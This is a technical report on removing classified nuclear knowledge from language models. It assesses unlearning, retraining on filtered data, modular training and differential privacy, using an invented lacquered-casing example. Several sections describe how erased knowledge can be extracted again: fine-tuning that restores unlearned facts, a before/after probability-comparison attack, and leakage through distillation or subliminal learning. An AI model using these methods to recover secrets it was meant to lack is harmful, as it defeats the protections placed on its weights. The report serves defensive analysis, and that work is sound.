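An average score can hide a large loss in one subject. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, Zephyr's score on the virology part of MMLU fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, about the level of guessing, and its computer security score fell from 65.0 to 45.0. The questions in both subjects are introductory, and the model was not supposed to forget the answers. College biology, which is slightly less related to the erased material, fell only from 68.1 to 63.2. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a 26-point loss in one of average size lowers the overall score by less than half a point.

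The closest experiment to removing nuclear knowledge is a smaller one in the same paper, which used RMU to remove ordinary physics from Zephyr. The model's physics score fell from 38.8 to 27.0 percent, but its mathematics score, which was supposed to be preserved, also fell, from 34.6 to 29.2 percent. Since guessing alone would score 25 percent, the model lost more than half of its measurable mathematics ability. Removing law did more damage, lowering the jurisprudence score from 71.3 to 37.0 percent.

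For RD, the forget set would hold weapons physics and the retain set ordinary physics, but both rest on the same equations. The virology result suggests that today's methods would also remove the ordinary physics closest to weapons physics. This would matter more to a weapons laboratory than to most developers, because the laboratory probably wanted the model for that physics.

An obvious remedy is to put the neighboring subject in the retain set. Li and colleagues collected general biology papers to do this, but RMU worked better without them because text too close to the forget set retaught the model the unwanted knowledge. They used Wikipedia articles instead, and suggested that better methods might be able to use the biology papers. Xiao and colleagues matched their retain sets to each subject, but their main results give MMLU only as a single average, which doesn't show whether the model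 kept its knowledge of virology.

### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory has fine-tuned a public model on its Heron archive and wants to release the result. The forget set is 300 passages about the casing, which has seven coats of lacquer, each cured for nine hours, over a cork lining. The retain set is 3,000 passages from an encyclopedia. The laboratory gives four-option tests to the fine-tuned model before and after running RMU, and to the original public model as a reference. The scores are invented percentages.

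| Test | Before | After | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron facts in the forget set | 88 | 27 | 31 |
| Heron facts found only in other memos | 84 | 39 | 30 |
| Ordinary lacquer chemistry | 74 | 51 | 72 |
| General knowledge | 68 | 67 | 67 |

The treatment worked, judging by the first and last rows. The reference scores 31 on the Heron facts because anyone who knows about lacquer can rule out a few wrong answers, and the treated model scores slightly lower. But the second row shows that the treated model still does better than the reference on facts that the forget set missed, so it has kept some of what it learned from the archive. It has also lost most of its lacquer chemistry, none of which was secret.

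The laboratory might then add chemistry textbooks to the retain set and try again. Suppose the chemistry score recovers to 69, but the score on the forget set rises to 36, above the reference. The textbooks may have helped the model guess better or brought back part of what the treatment had disrupted. The laboratory can't tell which from the score alone.

Every figure in this section comes from asking a model questions or measuring how well it predicts text. The published figures show that unlearning can change a model's answers under ordinary testing, sometimes with very little loss of general ability. Li and colleagues claim more for RMU, reporting that simple classifiers applied to a treated model's activations did only slightly better than guessing, and that an automated search for adversarial prompts failed to bring out the answers to the two questions they tried. But they designed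 RMU for companies that keep the weights on their own computers, and when they fine-tuned a treated model on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP score recovered.

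## The case for retraining without the classified data

A laboratory that erases classified knowledge from existing weights then has to show that the knowledge is gone. If it instead trains a new model without the classified data, it only has to show what data it used. Retraining also addresses the main worry behind permanent classification, that someone will eventually invent a better extraction method, because no method can extract a document from weights that the document never influenced.

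Researchers call retraining from scratch without the data "exact unlearning", which is untraining with ε and δ both set to zero. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, write that this retraining "provides a certificate to the data owner" that the data is gone. They were writing about personal data and privacy law, and they assumed the trainer was honest.

### Retraining in shards

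The usual objection to retraining is that it takes too much computation. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce the amount needed. The trainer splits the data into S shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between them. The system then combines the models' outputs by vote. To remove one document, the trainer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, which takes about 1/S of the computation needed to retrain them all.

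Slicing saves more. The trainer divides each shard into R slices, trains on the first, then on the first two, and so on, saving a copy of the weights before adding each slice. If the document was in the last slice, only the final stage needs repeating. With the same number of passes at every stage, the work grows in proportion to 1, 2, …, R, so

total work / work of the final stage = (1 + 2 + … + R) / R = (R + 1) / 2

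Together, sharding and slicing can reduce retraining by at most a factor of S(R + 1)/2, where S is the number of shards and R is the number of slices in each. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, that is a factor of 510. If the document was in the first slice of its shard, only sharding reduces the retraining.

Measured speedups were much smaller, because the researchers removed several examples from random places in the training data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 removals from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 removals from a set of house-number images. On ImageNet, a harder dataset, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 removals. Accuracy there also fell by 19 percentage points because each model had too little data, though starting from pretrained models cut that loss to about 2 points. A language model split into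 20 shards might well lose accuracy too. Recent work, such as *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), still concerns image classifiers.

But a laboratory's task is easier than removing random records, because it knows before training which files carry classified markings. It could put them all in one shard and later discard the model trained on that shard, or put them in the last slice and go back to the copy it saved before that slice. Either way, removing the marked RD would take no retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues consider a milder version of this, in which the trainer knows which records people are likely to withdraw.

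Chandler, the weapons laboratories' federated model, works in the opposite way. The three laboratories' weights are averaged after every pass through the data, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model*, so from the second pass on, each laboratory trains weights that the other two have already influenced. If one laboratory's data turned out to contain Restricted Data, nobody could simply subtract that laboratory's contribution from the weights, and the three would have to repeat the run without its data.

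### Going back to the base model

A laboratory that fine-tuned a public model doesn't need to retrain, because the unclassified base model is already what exact unlearning would produce. Releasing the fine-tuned weights would add only what the model learned from the classified corpus. If the laboratory removes all of that, it has nothing new to release, and if it keeps some, a reviewer has to decide whether that part is secret.

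The dilemma is worst for a corpus of only weapon designs, but real corpora are mixed. Suppose the Heron archive has 10,000 documents, of which only 300 contain RD and the rest are software manuals, safety procedures and purchasing rules. Most of what fine-tuning added is probably unclassified and useful, such as the meaning of in-house abbreviations or the quirks of an old simulation code. But the laboratory can get most of that by fine-tuning the base model again on the other 9,700 documents.

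The second run would miss any unclassified skill found only in the classified documents. A forty-page report may be classified because of one number, such as the number of coats of lacquer, and the rest may be the laboratory's best account of how lacquer cures. Filtering smaller pieces of text would help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. In the largest models, it slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing. A laboratory could remove the number of coats and keep the rest of the report, provided the remaining text did not reveal the number.

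So for a mixed corpus, the reason to clean the classified weights instead of retraining is to keep the unclassified skill that this kind of filtering would lose, which may be very little.

Having two versions of a model creates a risk of its own. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, show that exact unlearning can help expose the removed data if an attacker has the model from before the removal as well as the one from after it. Their attack scores each possible next token by

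log q = log p_after + w × (log p_before − log p_after)

With w above 1, this exaggerates the changes the removed data had made. Suppose the classified model gives "five" coats a probability of 0.35 and "seven" 0.30, while the clean model gives them 0.40 and 0.05. The classified model alone would answer "five". With w = 2, the scores are proportional to p_before² / p_after, or about 0.31 for "five" and 1.8 for "seven", so the attacker gets the right answer, "seven".

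Wu and colleagues tested the attack by supplying the first half of each removed passage. On one benchmark, the attack raised the share of second halves recovered exactly from 10.1 to 22.4 percent for a small model, Phi-1.5, and from 38.4 to 43.8 percent for Llama 2 7B. With the clean Phi model alone, the share was 0.4 percent. The attack needs the earlier model's token probabilities, so releasing a clean model does little harm while the classified model stays secret. If a laboratory released fine-tuned weights after an imperfect cleaning, an attacker could try comparing them with the public base model in the same way.

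### Keeping the classified part separate

A laboratory that expects to release a model can plan for removal before training. The simplest design uses adapters, such as the common LoRA type, which freezes the base weights and trains small extra matrices that adjust the network's calculations. If the laboratory uses classified data only to train an adapter, deleting that adapter restores the base model exactly. The laboratory in the example could train one adapter on the 9,700 unclassified documents and another, separately, on the 300 classified ones, and release only the first.

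Gradient routing does something similar during pretraining. Normally, every passage in the training data can change every weight. With gradient routing, passages on a chosen subject mainly change a reserved set of weights, which the developer can later delete.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested this with real nuclear text in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects. One subject was nuclear physics, with papers from the Energy Department's research repository and a preprint server. Their method, GRAM, gives each subject a small removable module. They scored a model's knowledge of a subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error on that subject. A score of 1 means the model knows as much as the ordinary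 model, and a lower score means it knows less.

By this measure, GRAM and LoRA adapters both came close to separate models trained on filtered data, while using a fifth of the computing. They stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. An unlearning method applied after training looked successful at first, but fine-tuning the model on about half a million tokens of the unlearned subject reversed most of the effect.

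When half the training data had no subject labels, filtering and LoRA both left knowledge of the unwanted subjects at 0.85, while GRAM left it at 0.60. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's lower score to absorption, meaning that once labeled examples have made a module good at a subject, unlabeled text on that subject mostly changes the same module. This would help a laboratory with badly marked files.

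The tradeoff with GRAM is that removal is not exact. In the 800-million-parameter tests, each batch of specialist text also had a 50% chance of changing the shared weights, so deleting the nuclear module leaves weights that nuclear text helped to shape. With LoRA, the base model is not trained on any nuclear text if the data is labeled correctly.

Selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Data Filtering*, is stricter. Text labeled for removal can change only the reserved weights. Unlabeled text still passes through the whole network, so the reserved weights can affect how that text changes the other weights. The researchers trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, reserved a small part of each layer for biology, and deleted that part afterwards. Restoring normal performance then took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as for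 a model trained with strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU. The method made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6 percent less efficient.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge from unlabeled text remains after deletion. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and left 20 percent of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. That is under 1 percent of the unlabeled text, but as long as several novels. The comparison also relies on average error, which can't show whether the model retained a particular fact.

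*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since tested gradient routing on larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, though to remove unwanted behaviors rather than knowledge. For RD, model size may matter less than the overlap between subjects. Roland and colleagues warn that possibly no method can separate abilities that overlap substantially, and weapons physics overlaps substantially with ordinary physics.

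### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of leaving data out. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final phase and restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

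They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo it, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

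The tests were also harder than the original WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer was enough to score 46 percent on the biology set, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored no better than chance.

Filtering did not stop the models from making good use of a passage in the prompt that contained the answer. This is a serious weakness for biological weapons, because much of the relevant literature is public. It matters much less for RD, since anyone who can paste a classified passage into a prompt already has it. Likewise, the fine-tuning result shows how slowly a model learns from dangerous text that the attacker supplies, but a reviewer of RD would worry about facts the attacker lacks. A model trained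 without those facts could supply them only by guessing or by working them out from public material, which is a separate problem.

*DETER* (2026) goes further than filtering. It trains models of up to about a billion parameters to do badly on medical text during pretraining, which makes medical knowledge harder to add later. This would be a poor tradeoff for RD because the method has to process the secret text to train against it, so the laboratory could no longer say that it had left that text out of training.

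### How classified content could get back in

Classified data would most obviously get into a supposedly clean training run through mislabeled documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, the Deep Ignorance classifier catches 98 percent of hazardous documents at a setting where only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. If 1,000 unmarked Heron documents were scattered through a general archive, a filter with that catch rate would still miss about 20. Laboratories can also use security markings to find classified documents, but new information can be RD before anyone has marked it.

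The old model can also contaminate the new one if a laboratory uses it to write practice questions or summaries for the new model's training. Checking that none of this text repeats a classified sentence would not be enough. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that rewritten text isn't inherently private, and that it may still be possible to detect which documents it was based on. Rewording doesn't protect RD, because the fact itself is classified.

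Distillation is riskier still. It trains a new model, the student, to match the outputs of an older one, the teacher. Some researchers use it to strengthen unlearning, but it can also pass on secrets. In experiments with image classifiers, *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) found that students picked up some of the private examples their teachers had memorized. This happened even when the synthetic training images looked nothing like the private ones, so a reviewer would not have found the leak by inspecting the training images.

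Something similar can happen with language models through subliminal learning. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on only those numbers sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which would limit its scope, but a laboratory that planned to remove the classified data later might well be using LoRA. A liking for cats is much simpler than a weapon design, so this is weak evidence that a specific secret could be passed on the same way. The safest rule is still to keep every output of the classified model out of the clean training run.

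Classified information can also reach the model through the people who design the training run. Suppose they train 32 clean models with different settings and release the one that scores best on a classified test about the Heron. Choosing one of N models conveys at most log₂ N bits about the test, which is 5 bits here. Five bits are unlikely to reveal anything useful, although they could specify a number of coats between 1 and 32. The limit rises quickly if the designers also use the test to choose training data. Deciding separately whether to include each of 1,000 public lacquer handbooks could convey up to 1,000 bits, and the final selection might show which handbooks describe the Heron's casing. The laboratory can avoid this by using only unclassified tests to make design choices.

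### Proving what went into the run

A reviewer would need a record of the whole run, covering the starting weights and their source, every training passage in order, the code, settings and random seeds, and copies of the weights saved during training. Given the routes above, the record should also give the origin of any synthetic text and list the tests that informed each design choice.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes the core of such a record and a way to check it. Training is nearly deterministic once the data, settings and seed are fixed, so a reviewer can pick a few saved copies of the model, rerun the training from each one to the next saved copy, and compare the results. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes sealing the record with hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data behind them.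 The trainer combines the hashes into one and signs it.

The reviewer also has to check the starting weights, because a developer could train on private data before starting the record. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests a statistical test of whether the starting weights are random. If a laboratory begins with a public model, the check is easier because the reviewer can compare the starting weights with the published file.

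Proving that a document was absent from the training data is harder. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. One of their checks uses a model's temporary tendency to do unusually well on text it has just trained on. This can help confirm that the trainer used the declared data. But in *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found it unreliable for detecting extra, undeclared data, which is what matters for RD.

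In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) conclude that, even in principle, neither the weights nor the training log can formally prove that data was absent, and that an outsider can only audit the process. They point out that each training step depends only on an average over a small batch of examples, and that a different batch can give almost the same average. A dishonest trainer could take the log of a run that used a Heron memo, replace every batch containing the memo with a memo-free batch that has nearly the same effect, and present a log that passes the checks. This may be less of a problem for a government laboratory, where an overlooked file is likelier than a forged log and reviewers could supervise the computers during the run.

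Liu and Sharma's own system makes forgery harder by signing the record as training proceeds. It stores fingerprints of the weights and data at each step, links them to the previous entry, and reruns a random sample of steps. Anyone checking the record can look up whether the run used a given passage. They tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and at the largest size it added at most 19 percent to training time. Its security depends on the trainer being unable to tamper with the program that signs the entries.

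Sampling is better at detecting many undeclared training steps than just one. If the system reruns 1 percent of steps, it will miss a single undeclared step 99 times in 100. It will miss all of a hundred such steps about 37 times in 100, and all of 500 less than once in 100. That is good enough to catch someone poisoning a model with many examples, but one stray memo might affect only a single step. A reviewer could rerun every step, but that would take roughly as much computing as training the model again. Even then, the record identifies passages by their hashes, so a search for the memo would miss a paraphrase of it.

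Zero-knowledge proofs would let a laboratory prove how it trained a model without revealing the data or the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapter fine-tuning the natural place to start, because only a small part of the model changes. Proving a large model's whole training run is still impractical. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an older image classifier. Their own method proves that a model achieves a certain score on passages the auditor chooses after the weights are fixed. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The proof is fast because it leaves out the training data, so it can't show that a run used no classified data.

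A clean run has less need for such secrecy because its data is supposed to be unclassified, and a cleared reviewer can read it to check. Sandia's initial share of the federated project's laboratory data is roughly 110 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 7,500 hours to read it, or nearly four years of full-time work. A team could read a fine-tuning corpus of that size, but not the hundreds of billions of tokens used to train a base model, which is a good reason to start from a model that is already public.

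## The case for training under a differential privacy guarantee

Retraining without the classified documents works only if the laboratory finds them all. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single record can affect the weights, whether or not anyone knows the record is secret. The limit is a theorem about the training procedure, so it holds against every attack on the weights, including those not yet invented. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) notes that virtually all the methods it covers keep their guarantees against attackers with unlimited computing power. Outside information doesn't help an attacker get around the limit either.

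Testing can't provide this guarantee, because a reviewer can only try known attacks, and even current tests can miss leaks. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, 2026) describes a model that passed standard audits but reproduced a hidden passage word for word in response to a single prompt.

The guarantee also protects against an attacker who holds the weights, which is the defense a laboratory needs if it wants to publish them. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that most deployed models expose only their outputs, but that objection does not apply to published weights.

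### What ε and δ mean

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible weights,

Pr[M(D) falls in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) falls in S] + δ

The inequality has the same form as the one that defines untraining, and the probabilities again come from the random choices in training. The number ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much likelier any outcome can become when one record is added or removed. The limit is a factor of e^ε, which is about 7.4 when ε = 2. The number δ is an allowance for outcomes that break this limit. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition. Researchers usually set δ to about one divided by the number of records. Definitions of certified unlearning use the same inequality.

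Suppose only one memo in the archive gives the number of coats on the Heron, and 1 in 1,000 models trained without it would answer "seven". With ε = 2, at most about 7 in 1,000 models trained with the memo would give that answer. But if 12 percent of models trained without the memo would answer "seven", the share could rise to 88 percent with it. Che proves that differential privacy controls extraction only up to a threshold, which depends on how well someone could have guessed the secret beforehand. Differential privacy also limits the memorization score, the difference a document makes to how often models get its content right. When δ is zero, the score can't exceed (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.76 for ε = 2, a loose limit for a secret with only a handful of possible values.

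### Clipping, noise and accounting

Most private training uses DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Martín Abadi and others set out the usual version in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). At each step, the program draws a random batch of B examples and calculates a separate gradient g for each one, meaning the direction in which the weights should move to fit that example better. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C. Then it adds up the gradients, adds random noise, and divides by the batch size:

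noisy gradient = (1/B) × [sum of g × min(1, C/‖g‖) + σC × Gaussian noise]

Finally, it uses this noisy gradient to update the weights as usual. A memo full of surprising facts might produce a gradient 40 times as long as C, and clipping shortens it to length C. The constant σ sets the amount of noise, which must be large enough that it is hard to tell whether the memo was in the batch.

Each training step uses up part of the privacy budget. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total privacy loss from the noise, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps. Adding up the worst case for every step would greatly overstate the loss, so Abadi and others invented a tighter method, the moments accountant. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) reports that the moments accountant could prove values of ε below 10 for the same training algorithm. In practice, a developer chooses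 ε and δ first and then calculates how much noise to add.

Each release also uses up part of the privacy budget. NNSA expects to retrain its models repeatedly. If a laboratory released a new version every year, each trained on the same archive at ε = 2, five versions could have a combined ε of 10.

### Why later processing can't weaken it

An attacker might fine-tune the released weights, run beam search on them or compare them with the public base model. Each of these calculations starts from the weights and doesn't return to the secret data. Suppose one gives the answer "seven". The weights that lead to this answer form a set, and the definition already limits the probability that training produces weights in any given set. So the same ε and δ apply to anything the attacker computes this way. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property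 post-processing invariance.

The proof assumes that training followed the procedure exactly. Batches must be chosen at random in the way the privacy accounting assumes, and the noise has to stay secret, because anyone who knew the random seeds could subtract it. A reviewer would want those seeds in the record of the training run, so the record could not be public. As with retraining, nobody can confirm the guarantee from the weights alone.

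### VaultGemma and the cost in capability

Google released the largest public test of this approach in September 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes a 1-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD on the 13 trillion tokens used for Google's earlier Gemma 2. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with each sequence of 1,024 tokens counted as one record. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch.

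Google ran the usual 50-token memorization test on about a million passages from the training data. It found no exact matches and no near matches (those differing by up to 10 percent). Every earlier Gemma model had shown some memorization on this test.

The loss of capability was large. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent. Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, scored 39.8 percent, and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, scored 6.0 percent. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked their claims against Wikipedia. On science topics whose Wikipedia articles were created after 2020, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct,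 against 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. The largest version of GPT-2, which had not seen any of those articles, scored 39.1 percent.

No language model larger than VaultGemma and trained from scratch with differential privacy seems to have appeared in 2026. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the proof that the method works at production scale.

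Scaling up is hard for two reasons. First, clipping fixes the size of the useful signal, but the program adds noise to every weight, so in large models the noise overwhelms the signal. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that, as a result, the usual rules for choosing a large model's learning rate from tests on a small one no longer work. It offers new rules, tested on models up to GPT-2. Second, extra computing sometimes barely helps unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this and finds that the best model size for a given amount of computing is typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it.

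A weapons laboratory can't easily get more data. Sandia's initial share of the federated project, about 150 million tokens, would make roughly 146,000 sequences of VaultGemma's length, less than a third of one VaultGemma batch. With smaller batches, the same noise is spread over fewer examples and obscures more of what the model could learn from them.

Fine-tuning a public model is more promising, because the model keeps its general abilities. The VaultGemma report warns that private fine-tuning does not protect the original training data, but that hardly matters if the base model was trained without secret data. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and found no significant damage to its existing knowledge. But private fine-tuning also added little new knowledge. On AI topics that were new to the model, ordinary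 fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. Private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8 percent with ε = 16, and lowered it to 31.6 percent with ε = 8. The gain in new knowledge would be the laboratory's reason for releasing the model, and the privacy noise removed most or all of it.

### Records and facts

Differential privacy protects individual records, but a fact that classification is meant to protect can appear in many records. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appeared in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many.

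Group privacy extends the guarantee from one record to several. Taking out two records means applying the definition twice, so e^ε becomes e^ε × e^ε, and the first δ is multiplied along the way. For k records,

ε for the group = kε

δ for the group ≤ k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ

With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ per record, a fact that appears in 10 records is protected only at ε = 20. The factor e^20 is about 485 million, and δ is about 0.07. (An exact sum gives a δ of about 0.008, but the factor alone makes the guarantee useless.) If one model in a thousand would answer "seven" without any of the records, the guarantee allows that share to rise to at most 0.7 percent with one record, about 5 percent with two, 40 percent with three and over 99.9 percent with four. A single long report could remove this protection, because it would fill many sequences and might state the number of coats in its summary, main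 text and conclusion.

Che shows that multiplying ε by the number of copies slightly overstates the worst case for memorization. Even with this correction, the guarantee gives almost no protection for ten copies at ε = 2, because the largest possible memorization score is still above 0.999.

A secret may stay protected even when the guarantee is weak. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each repeated between 1 and 50 times, then prompted four small models to complete them. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 2 2B reproduced 88 percent of those repeated 10 times. Clipping without noise delayed the leaks in some models but didn't reliably stop them. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, the researchers recovered none in 9,600 attempts, even though the group bound for 50 copies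 is a factor of e^250, a number with 109 digits.

This test result is encouraging, but it is not a guarantee. The attackers could only query the models, and Noor and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might find more. The private models also learned less overall. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.2 1B scored 47 percent when trained with DP-SGD and 81 percent when trained with clipping alone. Guessing would score about 33 percent.

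Diwan, Wang and Alabi got a different result when they tested VaultGemma itself. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, they chose about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9 percent for the larger Gemma 2 2B. They couldn't see Google's training data, so they don't know whether, or how often, it contained these passages. The result doesn't contradict Google's guarantee, because the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records.

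The amount of data may explain much of the difference. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a small dataset containing invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. VaultGemma has a much stricter ε, but it trained on billions of sequences in very large batches, which average out most of the noise. So a reviewer can infer little from ε alone about whether a model has learned a repeated fact.

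Differential privacy is an awkward fit for RD because it gives its firmest guarantee for facts that appear once, which an attacker who can only query the model is least likely to extract anyway. In a further test by Noor and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B after ordinary fine-tuning revealed none of 50 secrets when they appeared once and 90 percent of them when they appeared ten times.

### When the pattern is the secret

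A deeper conflict would remain even if every fact appeared only once. Dwork and Roth describe a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but Dwork and Roth don't count this as a breach of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data. Differential privacy is meant to let people learn such general conclusions while hiding who took part.

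With RD, the general conclusion may itself be classified. Suppose 400 test reports on devices like the Heron together show that a casing needs one coat of lacquer for every two millimeters of cork. Leaving out any one report would hardly change this rule, so a model could learn it under a strict ε. If the rule is RD, a model that has learned it well enough to be useful also reveals it, whatever the value of ε. The guarantee would still hold, because it limits only how much any one report can affect the model.

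*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) raises a similar problem for personal data. Private information isn't confined to single records, and when a whole community shares a secret, differential privacy gives it no strong protection. A weapons program is such a community, with thousands of documents about the same few secrets.

### Deduplication, larger units and rare facts

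One possible reply from supporters is that a laboratory could remove duplicates before training, so that each fact appears in fewer records. This works for exact copies, but forty reports may give the number of coats in forty different sentences. If the laboratory could find all forty, it could leave them out and would not need a privacy guarantee for that fact.

Another reply is to choose a larger unit of protection. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) protected all of a user's text together instead of single examples, with no significant loss of accuracy when there were enough users. A laboratory could count a whole document, or every document on one topic, as a single record. A document-level unit would fix the problem of the long report that repeats itself. A topic-level unit would cover all forty Heron reports if someone had sorted them correctly. But the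 noise has to hide the largest contribution any one unit could make, and a laboratory may have only a few dozen topics, while a phone company might have millions of users.

At the extreme, the laboratory could treat the whole classified archive as one record. That would protect the patterns as well as the facts, since the released model would have to behave much like one that was never trained on the archive. But the model would also learn very little from the archive, including the unclassified parts, so the laboratory might as well release the base model.

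*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) changes the definition to protect a secret passage inside a document. An attacker should be unable to tell whether the model trained on the passage or on a blank in its place. This is closer to how classification works, but it still protects only one passage at a time, and the paper acknowledges that related passages may reveal one another.

The most modest reply is to use differential privacy only for rare facts. The laboratory would first remove everything it knows to be classified, then fine-tune a public model on the rest with differential privacy. If its filter missed 20 memos about 20 different secrets, each would get the full one-record guarantee. If all 20 gave the number of coats on the Heron, the guarantee would barely protect that number. Differential privacy would make up for some of the filter's mistakes, but the model would be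 less capable.

### Who would set ε

It is unclear whether any authority has ever accepted a value of ε for classified data. The Energy Department's test is whether matter contains or reveals classified information, with no mention of probabilities. Someone would have to decide whether a model "reveals" the number of coats if training made the right answer up to 7.4 times as likely.

Government experience with differential privacy comes from protecting personal data. The US Census Bureau uses it, and in March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidelines for judging claims about it. In its announcement, NIST (2025) describes differential privacy as a way to measure the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. An authority reviewing RD would have to decide what counts as a record before it could choose an ε.

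## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it

A laboratory can get a privacy guarantee only by using a training method that provides one. If it already has weights trained on RD and does not want to retrain, it has to erase the knowledge from them. A reviewer will want to know whether the erased facts are gone or whether ordinary questions just fail to elicit them. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to recover erased facts.

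### How a relearning test works

Suppose an archive lists the number of coats of lacquer on each of 1,000 fictional devices, and the numbers follow no pattern. A laboratory trains a model on the archive and then has it unlearn all 1,000 numbers. A tester fine-tunes the model on 800 of them and asks for the other 200. The 800 numbers give no information about the other 200, so if the model gets far more of those 200 right than it would by guessing, the answers must still have been in its weights after the unlearning.

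Training on 800 numbers could restore 200 others, probably because unlearning often leaves the facts in place and adds a general tendency, such as producing nonsense whenever the text concerns lacquer. Training on any part of the subject weakens that tendency, so the model can produce the other facts again.

Suppose the model scored 70 percent on the 200 untouched facts before unlearning, 27 percent afterwards, and 65 percent after the tester's fine-tuning. Unlearning took away 43 points and fine-tuning brought back 38:

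share of the lost score that returned = (65 − 27) / (70 − 27) = 38 / 43 ≈ 88 percent

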